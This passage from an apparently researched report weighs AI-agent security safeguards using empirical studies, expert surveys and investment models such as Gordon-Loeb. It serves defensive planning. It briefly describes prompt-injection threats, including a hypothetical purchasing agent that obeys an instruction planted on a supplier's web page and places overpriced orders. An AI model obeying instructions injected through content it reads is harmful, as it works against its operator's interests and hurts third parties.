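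*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews studies of real systems exposed to real attackers that related security measures to outcomes that matter to a whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. Woods and Seymour found academic work through earlier reviews, searched for white papers from the insurance industry, and asked practitioners about studies by security companies. Eighteen studies qualified, seven academic and eleven from industry. From these they extracted 128 variables, each with a figure for how strongly it related to the outcome. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

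Attack surface management came first. It means reducing the number of places where an attacker could get in, for example by closing unused network ports or turning off features nobody needs. Patch cadence, or how quickly an organisation installs security updates, came second.

The clearest figures come from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims. For each measure, Marsh divided the chance of a claim among companies that answered no by the chance among those that answered yes. The last column below converts that ratio into a percentage.

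| Measure | Ratio | Claims among companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing weak settings and unneeded features) | 5.58 | 82% lower |
| Control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% lower |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% lower |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% lower |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% lower |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% lower |

These percentages probably overstate the effect of each measure. Marsh tested the six measures one at a time and did not separate their effects. Companies that harden their systems probably tend to take the other measures too, so each ratio includes some of the others' effects. Multiplying the ratios would mean that a company with all six measures had 144 times fewer claims than a company with none, which is hard to believe.

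Estimates of the benefit of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, depend heavily on what a study measures. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but Marsh tested eleven measures across whole companies and found that it had the smallest effect. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may install it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. If either explanation is right, a shop that relied on the 99% figure could overestimate its own protection.

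Similarly, having backups does not guarantee being able to use them. In a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, organisations with backups were no less likely to pay than those without. But organisations that were able to recover paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for those that were not. Woods and Seymour call this result somewhat tautological, but it is still a reason for the shop to rehearse its undo procedure before relying on it.

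Other findings concern specific products or management arrangements. One insurer found that 0.19% of companies running their own Microsoft email servers made claims, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. IBM ranked 26 factors linked to the cost of a data breach, placing an incident response team fifth, board-level oversight sixteenth and the appointment of a chief security officer eighteenth. The last two, which are the closest this evidence comes to the shop's governance committee, were associated with lower costs but not with the largest savings.

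Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it does. A coverage count misses this because it records only whether a framework includes the measure. The finding also makes a single effect size for "monitoring" hard to justify. The review can't show which measures work best overall, because researchers study what they can observe. Internet scans reveal open ports and old software but not internal permissions or human approvals, so researchers had fewer chances to find benefits from the measures closest to least privilege.

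Woods and Seymour work for Coalition, a cyber insurer, although Woods is also at the University of Edinburgh. Coalition's claims report is one of the 18 studies, and the company benefits if customers and governments trust evidence from insurers. However, the leading results don't depend on Coalition. Marsh and several academic teams also found that a smaller attack surface was associated with fewer incidents, and studies based on two other companies' scans ranked patching second. An ordinary IT team can also do both without buying an insurer's product.

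### When security appears to cause harm

Comparing companies that have a safeguard with companies that don't can get even the direction of the safeguard's effect wrong. In *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) show how simple statistics can link higher security spending or more diligent updating to more break-ins.

One cause is that the organisations attackers most want to rob also buy the most protection. Here is an invented example with 200 companies:

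| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 32 of 80 attacked successfully (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Small companies | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All companies | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The safeguard cuts successful attacks by a third among large companies and by half among small ones. But in the bottom row, companies with the safeguard suffer more attacks than those without it, because most companies with the safeguard are large, and large companies suffer more attacks. Someone who saw only that row might remove the safeguard even though it works.

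Woods and Böhme avoid this with a causal model, a set of explicit assumptions about what influences what. In their model, harm depends on the threat an organisation faces, its exposure and its level of security. Researchers can't observe these three factors directly, so they infer each one from signs. For example, good security might show up as quick updates, few open ports and careful settings, and exposure as revenue or the number of computers online. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, better security goes with fewer break-ins, especially in studies that measure security by several signs instead of one.

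Timing is another problem, because many companies buy protection after an attack. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues avoided this problem using an official survey of Israeli businesses. They analysed 993 companies that knew of a government security directive issued in June 2017. Companies with more precautions had more incidents, both in the raw data and after controlling for size, industry and internet use.

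They then used the directive as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many precautions a company takes but is assumed to affect its incidents in no other way. The 384 companies that fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey, and 42% of them had to handle an attack in the 12 months before the survey. The other 609 averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had to handle one. Dividing the 7-point difference in attacks by the 1.1 extra precautions gives about six percentage points per precaution, before adjusting for the kind of company. The full analysis gives a similar figure. For large companies that used cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 81% to 58%. For the riskiest companies, adopting all six basic precautions, such as strong passwords and supported software, lowered it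 from 80% to 42%.

The result depends on Gandal and colleagues' assumption that full implementation of the directive is a sign that a company was vigilant. But a vigilant company might also train its staff better or react faster, and the calculation would include those benefits in the effect of the number of precautions. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm, because "handling" an attack could mean dealing with a failed attempt, and only about a tenth of the companies that handled one reported any damage. The biggest limitation for a ranking is that Gandal and colleagues count precautions but draw no conclusion about which of them work.

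### What experts think

Where records are missing, an organisation can ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts about 27 measures for developers of the largest AI models, and 76 replied. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of them agreed that reporting safety incidents to bodies such as governments would be effective. The figures were 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, 59% to 79% for risk-focused governance structures, and 51% to 84% for filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

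The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned models such as GPT-4o, long before agents could do a day's work unsupervised. It also recorded how many experts agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, but not by how much. If 91% of experts agree that incident reports reduce a risk, they might all have in mind a reduction of 5%. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions are optimistic for a committee or an audit. Uuk and colleagues warn that the answers may overestimate practical effects. The answers also leave out costs. People from industry, who might know most about what goes wrong in practice, made up 8% of respondents.

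The survey did touch on overlap, because each expert also chose the best combination of ten measures. Restrictions on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, ranked somewhat lower in combinations than alone. Experts may have thought other measures already served the same purpose, though Uuk and colleagues say the difference could also come from inconsistent answers.

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate numerically how AI would change one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and nine agreed. For each quantity, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, adopts this four-part question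 to reduce overconfidence. The process is slow because the scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set would have been 50 estimates per expert, each with reasons. Murray and colleagues saved some effort by leaving out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

The nine experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges, reflecting more uncertainty, when their answers were far from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always did. The experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some gave narrow ranges even when their answers were far from the average. One expert apparently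 overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large.

In the combined results, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average loss above the middle half of all the simulated values. The same happened in the shop's own simulation, where the average of $156,000 lies just above the middle half.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In two of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that the AI available in 2025 made attacks less harmful, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. An organisation could make the same mistake if it estimates its losses with a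 wide range before it buys a safeguard and a narrow one afterwards. It would then credit the safeguard with a saving that came from a change in confidence.

These experts estimated what attackers gain from AI. They did not estimate what a company loses when its own agent goes wrong, or how much of that loss a safeguard would prevent. Their method would also work for agents, but it would need new estimates.

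Controlled tests are a third source. Testers attack the same agent with and without a safeguard and compare the attack success rates. This measures the safeguard's effect on a step of a scenario, but not how often real attackers try or how much harm a successful attack does.

### Are the numbers good enough to rank by?

The main objection to these estimates is that there is too little data on agent losses to support credible numbers. Suppose the shop has run its agent for two years without a leak. Even if leaks happened 1.5 times a year on average, it would have a 5% chance of seeing none in two years, so its record barely rules out that rate. To show with the same confidence that leaks happen no more than once in ten years, it would need 30 years without a leak, or 30 similar shops with one such year each. By a standard calculation, a study would need to observe about 470 shops with a safeguard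 and 470 without it for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the safeguard halves that rate, and by then the shops would probably be using different agents.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, noted that proven cases of theft and sabotage by employees are rare, take a long time to investigate and often stay partly secret, which is one reason security professionals resist quantitative models. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions yet. A critic could reasonably say that ranking safeguards by risk reduction per dollar gives guesses false precision, whereas a coverage count is a tally of actual citations.

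A ranking needs only the relative sizes of the benefits, and these can be fairly reliable even when the absolute figures are not. When two safeguards act on the same scenario, the most uncertain figures cancel. In the earlier example of the shop, approval removed half the expected loss from leaks for $10,000 a year, and least privilege removed two thirds for $20,000. Approval therefore prevents 1.5 times as much loss per dollar, whether leaks cost the shop $6,000 a year or $600,000. The shop needs the absolute figure only to decide whether either safeguard is worth buying.

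Large differences can also survive large errors. Suppose the shop's estimate of each safeguard's return could be three times too high or three times too low (a 90% range), with independent errors. The chance that the estimates put the better safeguard first depends on how much better it really is:

| True return of the better safeguard, compared with the other | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
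| 1.2 times | 58% |
| 2 times | 77% |
| 5 times | 96% |
| 10 times | 99% |

The shop will often get the order wrong when two safeguards prevent nearly the same amount of harm, but that mistake matters little. If it shows the range for each estimate, readers can tell a near tie from a clear winner. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing uncertain figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when the estimate is just "high".

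An organisation with no numbers could still use evidence. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR at Indiana University, describes a short list of security measures for local governments. The centre rejected sources that did not explain their methods, kept three, and scored each measure by how many of the three supported it. Twelve measures scored highest, including granting access according to need and keeping an isolated copy of important data. The score is still a count, without effect sizes, and one of the three sources, the Australian government's Essential Eight, is itself a list of recommendations. But the centre had at least checked how each source arrived at its advice.

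The reply fails when the ranking depends on rare, very large losses. Suppose the shop compares approval, which halves leaks, with a tested undo procedure, which costs $6,000 a year and removes three quarters of the loss from mass cancellations. These cancellations are fairly common, so the shop knows their yearly cost, about $20,000, to within a factor of two. The table treats both safeguards' effects as known and uses the earlier ranges for leaks.

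| | Approval of outgoing messages | Tested undo |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of return per dollar | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| Average return per dollar | $7.80 | $2.70 |
| Share of runs in which it ranks first | 55% | 45% |

Approval's average return is almost three times as high, but it comes first in only a little more than half the runs. About 40% of the average loss from leaks comes from the worst 5% of runs, which are the ones the shop knows least about. If an expert widened the cost range for a leak from a factor of five either way to a factor of ten, without changing the best guess, approval's average return would rise from $7.80 to about $12.90. The shop's experience so far can't show which range is right. The choice of curve also matters. Murray and colleagues use curves with a fixed upper limit for quantities such as damage, which excludes absurd values but also rules out any loss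 above the limit.

The errors don't cancel here, because the two safeguards act on different scenarios. They also don't cancel for a scenario that nobody has listed, because a safeguard against it gets a value of zero. Broad measures such as least privilege and a way to stop the agent quickly are probably undervalued most, because much of their value may lie in preventing accidents that nobody has thought of yet.

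The average loss may also be the wrong measure for the shop, because a $3 million leak might close it before quieter years could make up the loss. An alternative is value at risk, the loss that an organisation has only a small, stated chance of exceeding, such as 5% in a year. *A System to Calculate Cyber-Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) calculates it by simulating the losses that remain once an organisation's controls are in place. The shop could rank its safeguards by how far each one lowers value at risk instead of the average loss. It would still have to guess how bad the worst years could be, so it may do better to use the estimate to find the few losses it could not survive and buy protection against those first.

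## What do security investment models say about where to spend?

An organisation can't tell from loss estimates alone when to stop spending or how to split a budget among safeguards. Economists have built models for both decisions. Most extend the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which covers how much a company should spend to protect a single set of information. In these models, a company spends each additional dollar where it prevents the most loss. The number of frameworks that cite a safeguard doesn't affect that choice unless ignoring those frameworks costs the company money.

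### The Gordon-Loeb model

Let v be the vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. Let L be the cost of a successful attack, already multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks at all. The expected loss is then v × L. If the company spends z dollars, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the company wants the smallest possible total of

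S(z, v) × L + z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes an attack less likely to succeed, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. They worked out the result for two formulas, in which a and b measure how much protection a dollar buys:

S = v / (az + 1)^b

S = v^(az + 1)

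Take a retailer much larger than the online shop, with invented numbers. Half of all attacks on its agent succeed (v = 0.5) and L is $1.8 million, so its expected loss is $900,000. Using the first formula with a = 0.00001 and b = 1, the next dollar prevents this much loss:

avL / (az + 1)² = 9 / (az + 1)²

The first dollar spent prevents $9 of expected loss. The loss prevented by each additional dollar falls to $1 when az + 1 = 3, which happens at z = $200,000. At that point, one attack in six succeeds and the expected loss is $300,000. Spending another $100,000 would lower the expected loss only to $225,000, so the retailer should stop there.

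The two formulas can give very different advice about badly exposed systems. The table keeps the retailer's other figures and changes only the vulnerability.

| Attacks that succeed at the start | Best spending, first formula | Best spending, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34,000 | $62,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $264,000 |
| 85% | $291,000 | $560,000 |
| 94% | $311,000 | $74,000 |
| 95% | $314,000 | $0 |

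Under the second formula, an almost defenceless system is so expensive to improve that even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, concludes that organisations may get a better return from protecting information of medium vulnerability. The first formula doesn't support that conclusion, and a retailer with few recorded attacks can't tell which formula describes its system. Under either formula, though, a less exposed system may deserve the money first if protecting it is cheaper or a breach of it would cost more.

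For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb found that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The retailer's ceiling is about $331,000, well above the $200,000 it should spend. Ebel and Mitra (2022) report in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* that two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, independently proved that the ceiling holds for any formula that is "log-convex" in spending, which means that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

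The proof is short. Let h be the fraction of the remaining expected loss that the last dollar removes. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the remaining loss is at most vL × e^(−hz). At the best level of spending, the last dollar prevents exactly $1, so h times the remaining loss equals 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives

z ≤ vL × (hz) × e^(−hz)

Whatever the value of hz, the product (hz) × e^(−hz) is never more than 1/e, so z is never more than vL/e.

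*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) describes how better software for detecting unusual behaviour can reduce the best level of spending. If each dollar bought the retailer four times as much protection (a = 0.00004), it should spend $125,000 instead of $200,000, and its remaining expected loss would halve to $150,000. But when safeguards are initially weak, an improvement can justify spending more. Raising a from 0.000002 to 0.000004 would increase the retailer's best level of spending from about $171,000 to $224,000.

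### Dividing a budget among several safeguards

Suppose outsiders can also trick the retailer's agent into paying false refunds. The expected loss is $400,000, and protection against it follows the same formula, so the next dollar spent prevents 4 / (az + 1)² dollars of loss. The retailer should divide any budget so that the last dollar spent on each problem prevents the same amount of loss. If the last dollar spent on customer data prevented more loss than the last dollar spent on refunds, moving a dollar from refunds to customer data would reduce the total loss. A safeguard gets nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less loss than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

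| Budget | Spent on customer data | Spent on false refunds | Loss prevented by the last dollar | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $4.00 | $1,000,000 |
| $150,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $2.04 | $714,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1.00 | $500,000 |

With a budget of $150,000, an even split would leave an expected loss of $743,000, and spending everything on customer data would leave $760,000. The retailer should keep any money it has above $300,000.

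The relevant figure here is the return on the next dollar, which can be far below the average. The first $200,000 spent on protecting customer data prevents $600,000 of loss, an average of $3 per dollar, but the next dollar would prevent slightly less than $1. A manager who saw only the average might keep spending on a safeguard that had already prevented most of the loss it could.

*SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a planning tool that applies the same rule to separate segments of a company's information. In its example, deceptive emails cost a company $30,000 three times a year, and a $25,000 product would stop half of these attacks. The product saves $45,000, for a net gain of $20,000, or 80 cents per dollar spent. Franco and colleagues reject it because they require a net gain of at least $1 per dollar spent. That threshold is wrong because they have already subtracted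 the price. Any figure above zero is a gain, so the company should buy the product unless it has a better use for the money.

Ranking safeguards by return per dollar is less reliable when they can't be bought in part, as is true of many. In the earlier online shop example, approval of outgoing messages costs $10,000 a year and prevents $30,000 in losses, a return of $3 per dollar. Least privilege returns only $2 per dollar, but it costs $20,000 and prevents $40,000 in losses. If the shop has exactly $20,000 and only these two options, least privilege prevents more loss, because buying approval leaves $10,000 unused. If the shop can also buy tested undo, which saves $15,000 for $6,000, the ranking correctly favors approval and undo, which together cost $16,000 and save $45,000. When the list is short and the safeguards are expensive, the shop should compare whole combinations, which takes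 a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

### Adding a penalty for non-compliance

None of these calculations includes a coverage count. If two safeguards have the same cost and prevent the same loss, they deserve the same money, even if seven frameworks cite one and no framework cites the other. To give compliance a value, the company has to add a third term to the total it is trying to minimise:

S(z, v) × L + z + P(z)

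P is the expected penalty: the chance that a regulator, auditor or customer objects to what is missing, multiplied by the resulting fine or lost business. The return on a safeguard becomes

(loss prevented + penalty avoided) / cost

Suppose the shop's governance committee costs $30,000 a year and prevents $6,000 of loss, a return of 20 cents per dollar. A large customer will probably ask for a certificate that requires such a committee, and the expected cost of not having one is $45,000 a year. Including that avoided cost raises the committee's return to $1.70 per dollar. This makes the committee worth having, but it still ranks below least privilege, which returns $2 per dollar from prevented losses alone.

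The number of frameworks still doesn't matter. If five frameworks cite the committee but only one has consequences for the shop, the other four add nothing to the committee's value. Penalties also often depend on a set of safeguards. If the certificate requires documentation and logging as well, the committee alone avoids none of the $45,000. The shop should then value the three as a package and count the $45,000 once.

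When a law forbids something, a company can treat the rule as a fixed limit instead of a price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) does this for decisions that have a legal effect on a person, which an agent may not make without human review, regardless of cost. Complying then costs the company what it could have saved by letting the agent act alone. The company can still spend the rest of its budget where it prevents the most loss.

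### When a stricter standard lowers security

The penalty term assumes that complying with a standard doesn't change how well the company protects itself in other ways. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016) drop that assumption in *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*. They model a company with two safeguards. A standard sets a minimum for the one outsiders can check, and the company decides how much effort to put into the other. Complying also reduces the company's liability after a breach.

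Suppose an attacker has to get past both of the shop's safeguards. An auditor can easily check human approval of outgoing messages, but has more trouble judging whether the software keeps untrusted text away from tool calls. With neither safeguard, attacks would cost the shop an invented $100,000 a year. The shop has chosen a level of approval that stops half of them. Separating untrusted text would cost $15,000 a year and stop 60% of the rest, preventing $30,000 in losses. The shop therefore buys it, and 20% of attacks get through both safeguards.

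A new standard then requires the shop to improve approval. In some rows of the table, compliance also relieves the shop of a third of its losses.

| Attacks that approval must stop | Relief from liability | Does separation still pay? | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard (the shop chooses 50%) | None | Yes, it saves $30,000 | 20% |
| 70% | None | Yes, it saves $18,000 | 12% |
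| 70% | One third | No, it saves $12,000 | 30% |
| 85% | One third | No, it saves $6,000 | 15% |

In the third row, the standard is stricter than in the first and the shop complies fully, but 50% more attacks succeed. Approval stops more attacks, which leaves fewer for the separation to stop, and the shop pays only part of the cost of those that succeed, so the separation is no longer worth $15,000. This can happen even without relief. If the standard were 76%, the separation would save only $14,400, the shop would drop it, and 24% of attacks would succeed.

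The *Electronic Companion to “Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security”* gives the exact conditions. When an attacker must beat both safeguards, a standard at or below the level the company would choose on its own has no effect. As the standard rises above that level, security can fall until the standard reaches a turning point, and then security rises. Security falls only if the turning point is above the company's own choice, which requires either a large potential loss from a breach or enough relief from liability for complying. The turning point also rises with the company's potential loss, because a company with more to lose has probably put more into the unchecked safeguard and so has more to cut.

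A stricter standard can lower security only under much narrower conditions if the attacker needs to beat just one of the safeguards, as with two separate doors. Locking one door makes it more worthwhile to lock the other, so a stricter standard normally raises security. Let k be the share of the company's loss that perfect compliance would excuse. Security can fall only if k is more than half and the standard is above 1/(2k). If k = 0.8, for example, the standard would have to demand more than 62.5% of perfect protection. It would also have to pass a second threshold, which may be higher.

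Lee and colleagues prove that these outcomes can happen but don't estimate how often they do. Their model is still a reason for caution about coverage counts, because frameworks have to favour requirements that somebody can check. Before strengthening a safeguard to satisfy an auditor, the shop should consider which unaudited safeguard would lose its budget. A regulator also has to take the unaudited safeguard into account. When attackers must beat both safeguards, the best standard for the audited one is lower than it would be if the regulator ignored the other.

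### When the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling only for their two formulas and left open whether it held more widely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson gave an example that meets their general assumptions but can require spending up to 50% of the expected loss. This doesn't contradict the log-convex proof, because in any counterexample some later dollar must remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk than an earlier one did.

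Software often works that way. If the retailer rebuilds only half of its agent so that outsiders' text can't choose a tool, an attacker can still use the other half. Suppose the complete rebuild costs $600,000 and would stop 90% of the attacks behind the $900,000 expected loss, reducing that loss by $810,000. If no cheaper safeguard is available, the retailer should pay for the rebuild, even though it costs two thirds of the expected loss.

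When attackers choose the weakest point, the value of a safeguard depends on which others are already in place. Suppose an attacker has one try, and an attack by email succeeds 50% of the time while one through a planted web page succeeds 40% of the time. The attacker will choose email. If the defender protects email so that only 10% of attempts succeed, the attacker switches to the web page, and the chance of success falls only from 50% to 40%. Protecting the web page equally well then lowers it to 10%, three times the reduction from the first safeguard. If the defender had protected the web page first, that safeguard would have made no difference, because the attacker would still have used email.

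A more complex model adds insight here, although Gordon and Loeb, who considered only one threat, saw no reason to think it would. The equal-return rule depends on diminishing returns, so a company that follows it one dollar at a time may stop before reaching the purchase that makes the others worthwhile.

### Attackers who respond

The Gordon-Loeb model treats the number of attacks as fixed. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker sees how well the company has protected itself and then decides how many times to attack. Each attempt costs the attacker money and has the same chance of success, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

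In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs the company 10 units of money and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit, and 75% of attempts initially succeed. Under the original model, which assumes a single attempt, the company should spend about 1.7 units, which lowers the success rate to 27%. But at that level of spending, an attacker who can try again makes about 3.6 attempts on average, up from 1.9, and gets in 69% of the time. Under Ebel and Mitra's model, the company should spend about 6.9 units, after which fewer than one in ten attempts would succeed and attacking would no longer be profitable.

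Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure and can jump sharply after a small change in initial vulnerability. Moderate protection may add little safety as long as attacking remains profitable. This matters for prompt injection because an attacker can rewrite a malicious email and send it again at almost no cost. If attempts cost that little, there may be no affordable safeguard that lowers the success rate enough to discourage the attacker.

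Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the idea to AI systems. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Here the company chooses how much to spend on finding flaws before an attacker does, and how much on repairing the system after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Let m be the rate at which the company finds flaws and μ the rate at which it repairs a compromised system. The attacker gives up once

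m × μ ≥ (value of access per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of search

The company can therefore discourage attacks by finding flaws sooner, repairing the damage faster, or both. Fast repair helps because it leaves the attacker less time to profit. Accepting some attacks may still be cheaper than preventing them all.

The equal-return rule still holds in this model. The last dollar spent on each funded activity must reduce the expected loss by $1, after allowing for the attacker's response. Automated testing and human testing both find flaws, so the testing budget goes to whichever finds more per dollar. A coverage count could credit the company for having both.

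In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the attacker's costs are very low and the best plan puts all the new money into repair. Its total cost, including expected losses, is 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 if the company can improve only its search for flaws. The average time under an attacker's control also falls from 0.79 to 0.30 units. The values are illustrative and not based on recorded attacks, so the shop can't set its budget from them. But they give it a reason to find out what a fast way of stopping the agent would cost before it pays for another round of testing.

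Attacks also come in clusters, for example after somebody publishes a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this by having each attack temporarily raise the chance of another. In one simulation, every attack triggers 0.6 more on average. Those attacks trigger others in turn, so a background rate of 27 attacks grows to 67.5 in the long run. In the paper's numerical tests, a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did better than one with a fixed plan. A company can't adjust if it has already spent its whole budget, so it may be worth keeping some money in reserve.

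### Harm to outsiders

A company that minimises its own losses will usually spend too little to protect other people. Suppose a breach at the retailer would also cost its customers $3.2 million, which they never recover. Like the retailer's own $1.8 million, this figure is weighted by the chance of an attack. The retailer still spends $200,000. If it counted everybody's losses, L would be $5 million and it would do best to spend $400,000. The extra $200,000 would reduce the total expected loss from $833,000 to $500,000.

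That $400,000 is more than the $331,000 ceiling on the retailer's own spending. The ceiling only limits what is profitable for the company, so spending above it may still be worthwhile for society. Rules can help by making the company pay for more of the damage it causes. In Lee and colleagues' model, when a policymaker sets the best possible standard, security and social welfare are both higher if the company bears a larger share of the liability.

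Agents can do this kind of harm without leaking any data. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent at a manufacturer. The agent follows an instruction on a supplier's web page to treat a rival's prices as unavailable, and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer can find the overpayment in its accounts, but not the rival's lost sales.

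### Models made for AI agents

Gordon and Loeb take the vulnerable system as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets the company choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. The company's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where α is the extent of deployment and d is security spending. The AI's capability is θ, and μ now stands for how well the organisation is prepared to use it. The amount of damage a breach can do depends on λ, which is lower when the company limits each system's access and separates its data. Wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more harmful. Choi also assumes that companies give more capable AI broader access, so the damage rises with θ.

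If the company chooses d as well as it can, and λθ is at least 1, the best extent of deployment works out as

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The table uses μ = 5 and otherwise invented values.

| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment with high potential damage (λ = 4) | Best deployment with low potential damage (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

When λ is 4, improving the AI from 1 to 4 makes the company deploy less of it, because security costs grow faster than benefits. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. When λ is 1, better AI always leads to more deployment. Least privilege may therefore be worth more than the losses it prevents, because it can also make profitable uses of an agent safe enough to adopt.

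Choi calls the investments that lower λ "governance", meaning access controls, separated data and limits on how far a breach can spread. The result therefore supports creating a governance committee only if the committee brings those measures about. The basic model also takes λ as given and leaves out the cost of lowering it, so it can't show that least privilege is better value per dollar than monitoring. The paradox disappears if a company can use better AI without giving it more access. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that the survey doesn't directly test whether access grows with capability.

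Darapaneni and colleagues model human approval. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, at a rate β. The average cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

and the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5 and a review cost of $1, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if each one carries 30 cents of expected harm, but only 8% if each carries 80 cents. At $1 or more, it should review everything. The shop could use the formula to set separate rules for small refunds and for messages that contain customer data. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these values for real agents.

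Darapaneni and colleagues then apply Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit to the whole budget for controlling an agent's actions, including reviewers, records and automatic shut-offs. They say the limit holds "under broad assumptions" and conclude that the budget should not exceed a third of the expected harm. This is a broader claim than the theorem supports. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two formulas, and the later proof requires log-convexity. Darapaneni and colleagues don't mention this condition, and an automatic shut-off may not meet it, since a half-built one may be useless.

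A one-third cap is also lower than a 37% cap. Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, the retailer with 85% vulnerability should spend $560,000, or 36.6% of its expected loss of $1.53 million, but a one-third cap would limit it to $510,000. The error is much more expensive for safeguards that can't be bought in part. With an expected loss of $900,000, a one-third cap would limit the retailer to $300,000 and rule out the $600,000 rebuild, even if the rebuild were the only way to prevent $810,000 of harm.

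## Does compliance-driven spending reduce breaches?

Compliance-driven spending is money an organisation spends on security because a rule, an auditor or a customer requires it. It probably reduces breaches at organisations with weak security, but researchers have found little sign that more compliance helps organisations that already manage security well. Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals and card payments, two fields where security measures have been mandatory for many years.

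This evidence doesn't test a coverage count directly, because a hospital that obeys a privacy law isn't counting how many frameworks cite each safeguard. But an organisation that follows a coverage count also lets the people who write standards decide what it buys, so it runs the same risk of meeting written requirements without becoming much safer.

### How security chiefs choose

Few security chiefs calculate the return on a safeguard before they buy it. In *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security at large organisations, and asked them to rank their top three reasons for spending on security. "Perceived risk reduction" and compliance ranked far ahead of the other reasons, and only one executive chose cost reduction. When asked how they set priorities, the executives most often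 chose industry best practice and frameworks, followed by past attacks on their own organisation. Quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth, and most executives who chose them ranked them third.

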